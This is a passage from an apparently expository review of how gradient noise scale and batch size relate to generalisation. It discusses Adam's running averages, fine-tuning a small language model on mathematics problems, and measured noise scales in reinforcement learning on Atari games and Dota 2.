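The noise scale may also help to determine which optimiser settings generalise best. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, analysed how Adam's two running averages affect sharpness. Their theory predicts that averages of similar length work better with large batches, while the usual choice, a much longer average for squared gradients, works better with small ones. The switch should come at a batch size set by the gradient noise scale. Experiments with overfitting models and with one-pass training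 broadly agreed with the theory. Two models with the same η/B could therefore generalise differently because of these settings alone.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning trains a finished language model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, often for several epochs, so a generalisation gap can easily appear. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether gradient noise predicts this gap. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion weights, on mathematics problems for five epochs, and found that Adam still worked when they cut the batch size from 16 to 1. They aimed to save memory and didn't relate gradient variance or η/B to the gap.

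In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own actions, so it keeps producing new data. It can still overfit if it practises on a limited set of problems or game levels. Gradients also tend to be noisier, because the environment is partly random and it is hard to tell which action earned a reward. McCandlish and colleagues measured average noise scales of 1,000 to 20,000 frames for simple Atari games and about 24 million for Dota 2, a complex team game. These figures help in choosing a batch size for fast training, but they don't show whether noise predicts how well a model will do on problems it hasn't practised.
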